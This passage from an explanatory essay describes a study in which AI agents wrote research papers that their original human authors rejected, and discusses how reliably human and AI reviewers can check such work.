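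Research is even harder to check, because there may be no answer to compare it with. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents had six days, $3,000 of credit for running AI models, and extra computing power for experiments. They did all the engineering themselves and each wrote a paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence and that the agents had chosen their data and experiments poorly.

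The AI reviewers did better than one might expect from the results on correlated errors. The agents sent their drafts to other AI systems for dozens of rounds of review, and no reviewer recommended acceptance. The reviewers also raised many of the problems that the authors later found. But the agents, like Lakatos's teacher, didn't know what to do with useful criticism. They mostly added caveats and kept pursuing the same unpromising ideas.

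The study covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with a second model and saw nearly all the same failures, but companies have since released stronger models. The study's main strength was its reviewers, who had spent months on the same question, but few organisations could find such reviewers for every piece of AI work.

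Ordinary peer review would have been a weaker test. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in 2014 and 2021 in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and the conference would have rejected about half the accepted papers if it had repeated the process. Mathematicians may disagree about how much detail a proof needs, but they can usually settle whether a particular step works. Reviewers of machine learning papers also have to judge whether an experiment is interesting and well designed, and it is less clear what would settle a disagreement about that.

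Supervisors can still borrow parts of how mathematicians accept proofs. Much AI work contains claims that reviewers can check separately, such as calculations, quotations and code, even if nobody can specify the whole task. Reviewers can work alone before they see each other's verdicts, and a single objection can trigger a closer look instead of counting as one vote. Before relying on a panel, supervisors can test it on examples with known answers, as Hossain and colleagues recommend, and measure how often the reviewers are wrong on the same examples.

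This last precaution only works for mistakes that whoever wrote the answer key could recognise. If people and AI models share a blind spot, the key will contain the same error as the panel's answer, and the panel will be marked correct. For legal advice or a research plan, the best protection may be a reviewer with a different background and enough time to do some of the work independently.
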